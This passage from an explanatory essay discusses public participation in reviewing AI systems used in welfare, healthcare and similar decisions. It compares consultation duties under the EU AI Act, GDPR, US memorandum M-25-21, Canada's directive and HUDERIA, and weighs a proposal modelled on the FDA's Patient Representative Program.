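The review of American kidney allocation gives this case some support, because it took more than a decade and patients stayed under the old rules in the meantime. But a faster process might have produced a formula that gave people over 50 far fewer kidneys, and part of the delay went into choosing a different one. Participants' views can also change during the process. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees, who had helped people train models of their own preferences, found that many had different priorities by the end, so a quick survey would have recorded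 opinions they were about to change.

Cost is a weaker objection. Paying twelve reviewers €50 an hour for 20 hours would cost €12,000, about 2% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check and its consultants. Recruiting them and investigating their objections would cost more, but a careful team should do much of that investigation anyway. A hospital can also shorten the delay caused by a review by running it while the model is tested silently on current patients.

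There is little evidence about vetoes, because few projects have given participants one. An organisation could grant a limited veto. If two of the eight groups had to object before a system stopped, the chance of blocking a useful one would fall from 57% to 19%. Elected councillors could also override an objection if they published their reasons. They would keep their authority but find it harder to ignore a fault.

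Wide participation makes least sense for a simple technical question that a few experts can check. In *Refusing participation*, Lysen and Wyatt (2024) question the general call for patient engagement with healthcare AI. A patient may also have good reason to decline an invitation. But an organisation that invites fewer people should still look for those most likely to know about a fault, as the city in the housing case did when it traced people with closed files.

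### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before using them. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance models. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must report the result to a regulator.

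Article 27 doesn't oblige anyone to consult the affected groups. Recital 96, which explains the law but creates no duty, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of those groups where appropriate. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed requiring most organisations to do their best to involve these representatives and give them six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out.

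The Act's high-risk duties have been delayed, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as welfare and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 27 covers only listed uses, so it will apply from the earlier date.

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires an organisation that has to assess a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". The organisation can still protect commercial and public interests, which leaves it considerable room to avoid consultation.

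In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and offer people a way to appeal. They must also seek feedback from end users and the public, but they have wide discretion over when and how. End users can include an agency's own staff, who may not know what it is like to be a claimant. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced had specifically required agencies to consult affected communities. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements of the current memorandum.

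Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Independent experts must review systems above the lowest level. Departments must report in the questionnaire whether they have consulted people outside government, and consultation counts in their favour. They must also give people notice, an explanation and a way to challenge a decision, but these come after others have designed the system.

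The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an assessment method called HUDERIA in 2024. One stage is devoted to engaging the people a system may affect, but governments and companies are not required to use the method.

| Text | Is it binding? | Consultation with affected people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Yes, from December 2027 | Optional |
| EU privacy law, Article 35 | Yes, now | Required "where appropriate" |
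| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Feedback required, with wide discretion |
| Canada's directive | Yes, for federal departments | A question in the assessment |
| HUDERIA | No | A full stage of the method |

None of these texts gives affected people the power to stop a system. A city that wanted to give its reviewers a veto, or even a guaranteed response to their reviews, would have to create that right itself.

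### Patients inside the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has given patients a formal role for about three decades. People with AIDS had campaigned for a say in how the agency and drug companies tested treatments. Their campaign led to the Patient Representative Program, which recruits patients and caregivers with experience of a particular disease or device. They sit on advisory committees alongside scientists and consult with the staff who review new products.

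The FDA usually appoints them as special government employees, which lets them see confidential information. They must follow federal ethics rules and pass a check for conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a company that a decision could affect. According to the FDA, they don't need scientific or medical training, but they should be able to consider complex information. They have far better access than most reviewers of AI systems, but they only advise, and the agency makes the decision.

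The programme is one of several ways patients can address the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* also lists public comments, listening sessions and a committee made up entirely of patients, caregivers and their representatives. But patients aren't guaranteed a seat on every committee. The federation's *Advisory Committees for the 21st Century Recommendations Toolkit* recommends adding a patient representative to every committee whose membership the law doesn't fix.

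Representatives can also start at a disadvantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leveraging AdComm Membership* reports that many FDA advisory committee members join without knowing how the agency regulates products, and that patient representatives may lack expertise that other members share. It recommends basic training for all new members.

Conflict-of-interest rules can also keep knowledgeable patients off committees. With a rare disease, the few patients who know the most about a new drug may have worked with the company that makes it. Pink Sheet's *FDA Patient Affairs Office Needed To Improve Conflict Of Interest, NORD Says* reports that advocates for people with rare diseases wanted changes that would get more patients onto committees. The FDA replied that it could grant waivers.

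Loose rules have dangers too. The National Center for Health Research, a campaign group, argues in *The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition Testified at an FDA Listening* that people with strong industry ties often hold the separate seats meant for consumers. Its claim is about a different role, but it shows how a seat for the public could go to someone with other interests. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA doesn't publish how it judges the conflicts of interest of guest speakers at these meetings.

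### The proposal to copy the programme for AI

*A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Anna Lenhart, proposes a similar role for people affected by AI decisions about things such as housing, jobs and bail. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, would run a pilot that includes them in buying these systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would try involving them in its standards work, and Congress could add the programme to future AI laws.

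Lenhart argues that statistics alone can't settle whether a system is fair, because a system often can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once. People who live with the decisions should therefore help choose the measure. In Amsterdam, they could have helped choose how the city measured wrongful flags.

Procurement is a good time to involve representatives, because the government can still demand access or refuse to buy. But an agency choosing among finished products may find that every supplier has used the same poor label, so representatives should also help write the requirements before suppliers bid. The pilot would also miss many of the decisions Lenhart mentions, because courts, states and private employers make most bail and hiring decisions and can buy their systems without going through the federal government.

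An AI programme would need to change some of the FDA's rules. The FDA accepts only US citizens as patient representatives. If an AI programme copied that rule, non-citizens couldn't serve, even to review a model that wrongly flagged them more often than citizens. A strict ban on financial interests could also exclude a benefit recipient because the decision affects her income, even though that effect is the reason to consult her. The ban should cover ties to suppliers but exempt her interest in a correct decision.

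Lenhart acknowledges that participation can be just for show, exploit people or leave out those who can't easily attend, and that the FDA's programme has struggled with the last two problems. It is also hard to tell how much the agency's work with patients has achieved. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Feedback On Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2026) reports that in May 2026, almost ten years after Congress told the agency to collect patients' views during drug development, the FDA was still asking how a related series of patient meetings had influenced research and medical practice. An AI pilot could collect this evidence from the start by recording what each representative objected to and what the agency then did.
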